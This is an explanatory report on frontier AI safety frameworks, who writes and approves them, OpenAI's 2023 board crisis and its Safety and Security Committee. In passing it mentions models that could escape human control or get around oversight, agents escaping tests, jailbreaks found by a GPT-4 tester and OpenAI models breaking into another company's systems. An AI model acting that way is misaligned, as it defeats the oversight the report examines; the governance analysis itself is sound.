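# What a Board or Regulator Learns When It Approves an AI Safety Framework It Did Not Write

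## What is in a safety framework, who writes it and who approves it

A safety framework is an AI company's written policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what the company must do once a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a published framework, though the list predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, names these company policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

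AI companies write their own safety frameworks. In this report, "the drafter" means the staff and executives who write the framework and produce the evidence on whether the company follows it. "The ratifying body" means the board, board committee, trust or regulator that then approves the framework, oversees it or simply receives it. The ratifying body usually has not written the thresholds or run the tests. What it learns by ratifying the framework, and whether its approval makes anyone more accountable, depends first on what the framework contains.

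### The parts of a framework

Every framework has a scope: the models, uses and risks it covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers major changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and AI agents that substantially extend what models can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. When coverage is unclear, a group of OpenAI staff leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies.

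A framework's scope also determines which harms it covers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas of AI capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 version of its framework, saying the risks did not fit its criteria. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps an exploratory category for harmful manipulation. A director who approves either text takes a position, perhaps unknowingly, on whether it should cover mass manipulation.

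OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. This framework sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and restores manipulation as a covered risk. "OpenAI's safety framework" can therefore mean either of two documents with different scopes.

The framework next sets out capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must provide stronger protection. Some thresholds are defined by the work a model could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for automated AI research at the point where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as met if AI progress ran at double its earlier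 pace and automation was a plausible cause.

The trigger, as distinct from the threshold, is the event or finding that obliges the company to act. In practice it is usually someone's formal decision that a model has reached the threshold. A model can have the ability a threshold describes for weeks with no trigger, because nobody has tested for it or signed the finding. Google DeepMind tries to leave a margin by setting "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the dangerous level itself. Its staff then assess how close the model is to that level and write a response plan. If they judge the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold.

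A framework also sets out the safeguards the company will apply once a trigger has occurred, such as tighter security around the weights, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. The strength of this commitment varies. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It cites a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one stops while others carry on. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly,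 stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

The last part of a framework is its rules for amendment, which are important because approval of one version can soon be out of date. Anthropic (2026) records four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and a fifth took effect on 8 July.

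### One threshold, from test result to required action

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, which a model has now crossed, shows how the parts of a framework connect. It has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only the goal.

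Before a release, OpenAI's staff run a set of automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. The staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. The SAG can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or order a "deep dive", such as attack exercises by human experts. The scores alone do not determine the finding, which OpenAI describes as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

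If the finding is High, OpenAI must have strong security controls, protections against misuse before any outside release, and protections against a misbehaving model before large-scale use inside the company. The staff describe these in a Safeguards Report, the SAG recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

After a finding of Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 no such standard existed. OpenAI wrote that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

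In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level, and that new monitoring was adding about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold in further tests, the first OpenAI model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.

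The threshold worked in that OpenAI ran the tests, made an unwelcome finding and published it. But anyone who endorsed the 2025 text had endorsed a fairly precise trigger and a halt that would last until OpenAI's own staff had written down the conditions for ending it. There is a reasonable defence of this gap, since safeguards designed for a model that does not yet exist may well be the wrong ones. Google DeepMind likewise reserves the right to choose specific protections when a model reaches the relevant level. Still, the most consequential part of the framework was blank when it was approved, and OpenAI was going to fill it in under commercial pressure.

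### Why the drafter also holds the evidence

The reasons are mostly practical. Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires access before release, often to a version without its refusals, along with a lot of computing power and skill at drawing out what the model can do. Hardly anyone outside the company has all of these, and companies guard their weights and training methods closely. So the people who know enough to write a sensible threshold are also the ones who run the tests against it. At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, a recurring document on the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for going ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of the policy, proposes changes to it and decides how to interpret it.

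The same offices also produce the evidence about compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the testing interval to six months.

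These lapses are not scandalous, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. The late tests look trivial, but the weak ones look more serious, because a test that fails to bring out a model's ability can make the model appear not to have crossed a threshold. Anthropic had recorded that weakness in an internal report, where an outsider could hardly have found it. The company discovered the lapses, graded their seriousness and rewrote some of the rules it had failed to follow. A board that approved the new text would have been relying on Anthropic's own account of how the old one had worked.

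Under OpenAI's framework, management also controls who produces the evidence, because it decides what resources the work gets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a director reading a Capabilities Report would want to know who wrote it and whether the same people wrote the last one.

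Outsiders do some of the testing and review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for independent external testing on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. It runs past ninety pages, which gives some idea of how much material faces whoever must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's abilities only where it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

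### Six roles that pass for approval

When a company says its board "approved" or "oversees" its safety framework, it can mean any of at least six arrangements, some stronger than others.

When a body must approve a framework's text, no change to it takes effect until the body agrees. Anthropic's board has this power over the Responsible Scaling Policy. Approving a release is a separate decision that a particular model can be released, given its test results and safeguards. A body may have only one of these powers. If it approves only the text, it has agreed to a procedure and may never see a model's test results.

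In consultation, the body gives advice that the decision-maker can decline. Before it changes the policy, Anthropic's board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees elect part of the board. Oversight is looser because decisions don't have to wait for the body, though it may ask for information, look into decisions and sometimes reverse them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has this role under the Preparedness Framework. The SSC is a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

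Notification comes after the decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally receive each Risk Report after management has approved it. A regulator may also just receive the document, as in the European Union, where it can then ask questions. California requires companies to publish their frameworks but does not approve them.

### Who decides at three companies

The table compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It leaves out Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frameworks. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026, and Google DeepMind listed 3.1 as its latest version in July.

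| Framework | Who proposes changes | Who approves changes | Who decides on a release | Who hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026) | No set proposer; the SAG reviews proposals and makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designee, through the ordinary decision process | The chief executive or a designee, after the SAG's recommendation | The SSC, which can review decisions and require reports; the board can reverse a decision |
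| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The chief executive and the RSO | The board, in consultation with the LTBT | The chief executive and the RSO | The board and the LTBT, which receive the Risk Report and the internal feedback on it |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No set proposer; the company reviews the framework at least once a year | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | The "appropriate governance function" | Government authorities, where the company finds an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

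In the release column, the approver is part of management. OpenAI's SAG reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but it is not independent of management, which appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who has the final say within the group. Management can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Changes to the framework also go from the SAG to the chief executive, so the 2025 text does not require the board's consent to amend it. The board can step in and reverse a decision, but it must first learn that the decision was made.

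Anthropic's board must approve the policy, but two executives decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy as a result. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the Risk Report. This exception is sensible because a company racing its competitors can easily find that argument persuasive.

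The clauses on release and amendment in Google DeepMind's framework do not name the body responsible for either decision. They provide for "review" of a new version, whereas Anthropic's policy provides for approval. The single-paragraph section on governance describes the company's internal structure as well established and comprehensive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. That seems fair. Google may well have a capable committee doing this work, but a reader of those clauses cannot tell whether its members are also responsible for the product they are judging.

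There are reasons to leave release decisions with executives. They know the evidence, they can act within hours, and a board that had to sign off every model update would soon stop reading what it signed. The drawback is that the executive who accepts the risk also runs the business that gains from the release, and the directors rely on that executive's account of the decision.

### Three tests of accountability

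Whether a ratifying body's approval makes anyone answerable comes down to three conditions.

1. The body can say what the framework covers and what triggers action.
2. It can find out whether a trigger has been met.
3. It bears a consequence if it does not act.

It can be hard to say what a framework covers. At Google, for example, whether the framework requires safeguards on models that only employees use depends on the risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the deployment safeguards are a condition of outside release but not of internal use. For models that could speed up AI research or escape human control, they are also a condition of high-risk internal use. A director who said that the framework covers internal models would be wrong about weapons and cyberattacks, and that mistake could matter.

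To find out whether a trigger has been met, a director has to know which question to ask, and the answer comes from the drafter. This is true even though OpenAI's committee can require reports and Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches. Sometimes the drafter is unsure too. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. A board told only that the model had not crossed the threshold would know much less than its own staff. To meet this condition, the body needs to hear both the finding and the doubts about it, preferably from someone with no stake in the release.

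OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks give their boards powers and information, but neither specifies a consequence for a director who receives an alarming report and does nothing. Such a consequence could be legal liability, the loss of a seat, or public blame of named people. Any penalty would have to come from company law, a regulator, or whoever appoints the directors.

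## OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2022 to 2023: directors who were not told

In 2023 OpenAI's board had about as much formal power over management as a board can have. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company building the models, owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. By the following Tuesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

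Much of the public evidence about what the directors knew comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. Musk accused Altman and the company of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The trial, in Oakland in April and May 2026, put sworn testimony from former directors and executives on the public record. That testimony needs some care, because Musk's lawyers selected much of it and few of the witnesses were neutral. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had founded a competing company. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

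The events also came before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The rule at issue was simpler and required the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review a planned release. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* explains that OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, had created the DSB to review potentially risky models before release. The DSB was an operating body, separate from the board of directors.

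Even the DSB's review was rough. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who joined the board of directors in late 2021, testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director therefore needed to know whether the DSB had reviewed a model, which should have been the easier thing to learn, and how much its review was worth. Nearly all the evidence concerns whether a review took place.

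Four episodes matter, and press accounts sometimes merge them.

| Episode | When | What happened | How directors found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI released the product without telling the board beforehand | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter |
| GPT-4 test in India | 2022 | Microsoft used the unreleased model in Bing before the DSB had reviewed it | Altman did not tell them; Toner learned of it later |
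| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Winter 2022 | Altman told the board that the DSB had approved all three, but it had approved one | Toner asked for the documentation |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Autumn 2023 | Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a model from DSB review | From Altman, who said the model needed no review, and from screenshots that Murati gave Sutskever |

### The launch of ChatGPT

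Toner had been a director for about a year when ChatGPT came out. She testified that she was not surprised to learn about it from Twitter, because she was used to the board not being very informed. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, gave a similar account. She said the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that a launch of that size had happened without any communication to directors, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. Zilis had worked at three of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her word alone might not carry much weight. But her account agrees with Toner's, and Toner had told much of hers on a podcast in 2024, two years before the trial.

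ChatGPT ran on an older and weaker model than GPT-4, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected it to become one of the most widely used products in the world, so an executive could honestly have thought the launch too minor to report to the board. This is a decent defence of Altman's motives, but it still means the directors would hear only of the releases that management already considered important.

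Piedmont Exedra links Toner's complaint to the release of "ChatGPT-4", apparently confusing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) and Robertson and colleagues both link it to the launch of ChatGPT, which fits the Twitter story better.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India as part of a new version of its Bing search engine. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had not yet released the model. The DSB had not yet reviewed it either.

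Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and joined its artificial general intelligence readiness team, described the episode in court. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she thought the model did not pose a huge risk. She objected because she believed OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, with safety processes that people knew it followed reliably.

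Campbell's judgment of the risk deserves weight because Musk's side had called her to testify and she had no obvious reason to play the danger down. Nobody has shown that the test hurt anyone. But the DSB was supposed to judge the risk before the test, and Microsoft could hardly disclaim that rule, since it had helped create the DSB.

The directors had a separate complaint. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman failed to tell them that Microsoft had run the test without approval. How soon Altman knew is less clear, and that affects how harshly one should judge him. Either way, a review that should have happened had not, and the directors did not hear about it from Altman, who reported to them.

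The directors also knew little about the model. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan describes being one of the people OpenAI asked to attack GPT-4 before its release. He writes that the board had not tried the model and did not know about its jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety rules. This is one tester's account, and it reflects poorly on the directors as well as management, because a director could have asked for access.

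### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. TBPN Digest (2025), a rough summary that misspells several names, says that Toner asked for the documentation and found that only one had been approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the same numbers. The evidence is weaker than for the other episodes because it rests on a journalist's reconstruction from insiders' accounts. Neither summary explains what the enhancements were.

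If the account is right, it is the one case in which a director checked a statement against the records and got a clear answer. Altman had made a specific claim about a specific approval, so she could ask for the paperwork. She had no such claim to check for the India test or the launch of ChatGPT, and a director cannot ask about a test that nobody has mentioned.

Toner asked for records and apparently got them, so management does not seem to have kept all documents from the directors. The board could presumably have made such requests routine by asking the DSB for a list of every model it had reviewed, with dates. That list would have exposed the false claim about the enhancements, but it might not have revealed the India test unless the directors also had a list of every place where OpenAI's models were in use.

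### GPT-4 Turbo and what the lawyers said

The last episode, in autumn 2023, concerned a newer version of the model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the new version did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

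Peters does not name the model. The link to GPT-4 Turbo comes from Sutskever's deposition. One section of his memo to the directors accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, called this "the Turbo matter".

Accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo went through DSB review. Piedmont Exedra, summarising Toner's testimony, reports that OpenAI released the model in November 2023 without a review, and that Altman told the board the model did not need one. Murati says that she sent it through the DSB. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether it had gone through, he said that he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, although he had thought at the time that he knew.

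Murati is the better witness on this point because she was the executive who dealt with it, not Toner. The two accounts could both be partly true if the review happened late, or if nobody told the directors that Murati had insisted on one. The DSB's records would settle the matter. Without them, it is unsafe to conclude that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review. The evidence is much stronger that what Altman told Murati about the legal advice did not match what Kwon told her. Altman may have misunderstood his lawyer rather than lied, but Murati had to make a separate inquiry to discover the discrepancy.

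The uncertainty also affects the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour. Piedmont Exedra's report on the eighth day of the trial explains that Schizer gave opinions on facts that Musk's side hoped to prove. One was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

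If Murati is right, the first half of that assumption is false and the opinion is much weaker. The part about false statements still holds, as does Schizer's more general view that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. But *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes Schizer on the importance of following review procedures, and the only missed review in the article is the one in India, so a reader would naturally assume that he was talking about Bing.

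### How the staff's evidence reached the directors

By autumn 2023 the directors' main source of information about management was other managers. Sutskever, both a director and the chief scientist, approached Toner with serious concerns about Altman. He then talked with her, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the three directors from outside the company. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

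Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The memo gave the outside directors far more information than Altman had, but its sourcing was weak. Sutskever's account of what Kwon had advised about GPT-4 Turbo came from Murati, who had heard it from Kwon. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. He also included, without checking it, a claim about Altman's departure from an earlier job that had reached him through two other people. Asked why he had not spoken to the people named in one section, he said it had not occurred to him. He suggested in the memo several people the directors might want to interview,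 but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

He has since changed his mind about the method, though he denied that new facts had changed his view of the matter itself. He told Eddy that second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but that it is "an invitation for further investigation". That seems right, though he realised it only two years after voting to dismiss a chief executive.

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been on the board since 2018, said the directors were responsible for overseeing the for-profit company and did so mainly by relying on what Altman and its other managers told them. She said they did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" that this information allowed them to make informed decisions. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted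 to remove Toner, who had co-written a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI.

### Altman's account, the WilmerHale review and the verdict

Altman denies deceiving anyone. He told the court that he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board and had not been trying to mislead it, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Under cross-examination, he spoke of a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he also said he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

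A misunderstanding could plausibly explain any one of the four episodes, but it is harder to believe that misunderstandings explain all four. Toner said that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. However, people who distrust someone tend to find patterns, and the memo describing this one relied heavily on one executive's screenshots.

After Altman's return, a special committee that included the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in its relationship with Altman and a loss of trust between them, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm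 found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

OpenAI can fairly cite this finding against anyone who claims that the directors fired Altman because they had discovered a dangerous model, since they had not discovered one. But Toner testified that Altman had failed to give the board candid and complete information about safety risks, and that is also a complaint about trust. The finding and the testimony are reasonably consistent if the directors had no particular product in mind but had stopped believing what they were told, including about safety.

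It is difficult to judge from outside how good the investigation was. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he was too removed from the process to assess its integrity.

The trial did not settle whether Altman misled the directors, whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB, or whether the board was right to dismiss him. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims against OpenAI of unjust enrichment and breach of a charitable trust. Musk said that he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the deadline for suing, the court neither endorsed nor rejected the former directors' testimony.

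### Why the power to dismiss did not supply information

For a few reasons, OpenAI's chief executive did not keep the board well informed, even though its power to fire him gave him an incentive to do so.

The directors' only really strong power was to dismiss the chief executive. The questions they needed answered were small, such as whether the DSB had reviewed a particular model and when, and no board would threaten to fire a successful chief executive over one late answer. Because each lapse was too minor to justify dismissal, the power to dismiss did little to prevent the next one.

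The directors needed evidence before they could dismiss Altman, but he controlled most of it, so they gathered it privately from his subordinates. Secrecy made it harder to take the next steps a careful investigator would take, such as interviewing Kwon or putting the allegations to Altman, and the directors acted without fully testing their case. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters.

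After dismissing Altman, the directors were reluctant to say why. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Murati had supplied most of the material in the memo, yet she testified that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Besides loyalty, they had a financial motive, since the dismissal coincided with an offer to buy their shares. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who came with him.

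A dated list of DSB reviews, with the missing ones marked, would have given the directors something to show employees besides a judgment of Altman's character, though it might not have changed the employees' minds. Months earlier, the board could also have used it to raise a missed review at an ordinary meeting and ask for an explanation. To do that, the directors needed a regular report from the DSB that did not pass through Altman, which their right to dismiss him did not give them.

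The directors were partly at fault. They served part-time, and Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. He did not think that Toner came to every meeting in person. TBPN Digest says that the two were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to evaluate the risks of GPT models, and that the board deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add. It says the deadlock arose because Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, blocked the candidates other directors wanted. If so, the directors had trouble judging management's claims partly because management influenced who joined the board.

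McCauley concluded that companies could not fix this alone. She told the court that it was "very suboptimal" for everything to come down to one chief executive when the public good was at stake, and that this was a reason for stronger government regulation. She and Toner had already argued in the Economist in 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Campbell worried about the directors who took over because she thought they lacked the same kind of safety experience. OpenAI added an AI safety researcher, Zico Kolter, to the board in August 2024, and he testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

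## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

After the events of 2023, OpenAI's new board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which began in May 2024 as an advisory group with Altman among its members. By the end of 2025 it was independent of management and could halt a model release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written its role into their agreements with OpenAI. Its chair has testified that it uses its powers. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the public still does not know whether the committee had heard about the warning signs.

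### From advice to a power to halt releases

Six of the nine members of OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee worked for the company whose safeguards they were reviewing. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The other three members were directors Bret Taylor, who chaired the committee, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days for its review and could only make recommendations to the full board.

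In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, but Altman and the employees were no longer members. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until management had dealt with its concerns.

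In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to bring its safety rules together in one framework, with clear criteria for launching a model, and said that the SSC would approve it. Seven months later it published the current Preparedness Framework, which does not mention SSC approval and which management can amend without the committee. The SSC may have approved the 2025 text in private, or OpenAI may have meant a different document.

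The committee's strongest powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, describes the ones that bear on safety:

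- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, with a duty only to the nonprofit's mission. It oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models, and can require it to reduce a risk or halt a release.
- When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
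- The corporation must give the nonprofit the money and staff that it reasonably needs.

The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

The scope of the SSC's power is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee a right of approval over "safety and security" actions, the board resolution that sets out its authority, or how it interprets that phrase. The right presumably covers the release of a new model. It is much less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to restart a risky training run, or to run a test in which models practise attacking software. Both questions arose in 2026.

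### Where the committee enters the chain

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, management decides, and the SSC oversees. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. Management can reject them, and it accepts any remaining risk.

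OpenAI does not set a point at which the SSC must review a model. The framework has no provision for routinely sending the committee the SAG's written reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. The committee can demand more, but it also has to ask.

The framework also predates the agreements with the attorneys general, and OpenAI has not updated it to include the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI's practice may be closer to the agreements than to the framework. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

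If OpenAI needs the committee's agreement, it can't release a model until the members have considered it. But if the committee only oversees releases, OpenAI will release the model unless a member notices a problem and objects in time.

### Is OpenAI's second framework weaker?

OpenAI published its second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists four commitments it considers missing.

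Its most serious complaint concerns the Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt development of a Critical model. The newer framework defines its top tier of cyber capability in nearly the same words as Critical but does not require a halt at that tier. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and allows further development where the risk is acceptable. The second provision could imply a halt where the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI would decide what is acceptable.

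The coalition is also right about OpenAI's unreleased models. The newer framework applies to them only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. That might well cover agents that escape from a test, but it would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan an attack. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against both dangers during development, once a model is Critical.

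The coalition's complaint about outside testing is weaker. OpenAI's wording has changed from "will" work with third parties to "may" seek outside input, but the older promise had conditions that kept it from ever being firm. The coalition also objects that the SAG has lost its formal responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The newer text does omit this, but it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making, which describes the SAG's role in full.

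The newer framework is stronger in other respects. It has a lower threshold for severe harm, covers manipulation, and includes a full risk category for loss of control and a process for reporting safety incidents to the authorities. OpenAI must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it.

OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, and the new Frontier Governance Framework as a way to apply the relevant parts to legal requirements. That fairly answers the charge that OpenAI has abandoned the older framework. But OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law and can face penalties in the state for breaking it, and that document doesn't include the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt.

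The newer framework slightly improves the SSC's position. OpenAI commits to having material updates "presented" to the committee "for oversight", and also to the board of its Irish subsidiary, a step not required for changes to the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI's legal department runs the process, and updates don't need the committee's consent. They can also take effect before they are presented.

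### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC does more than listen to briefings is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman. He described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back.

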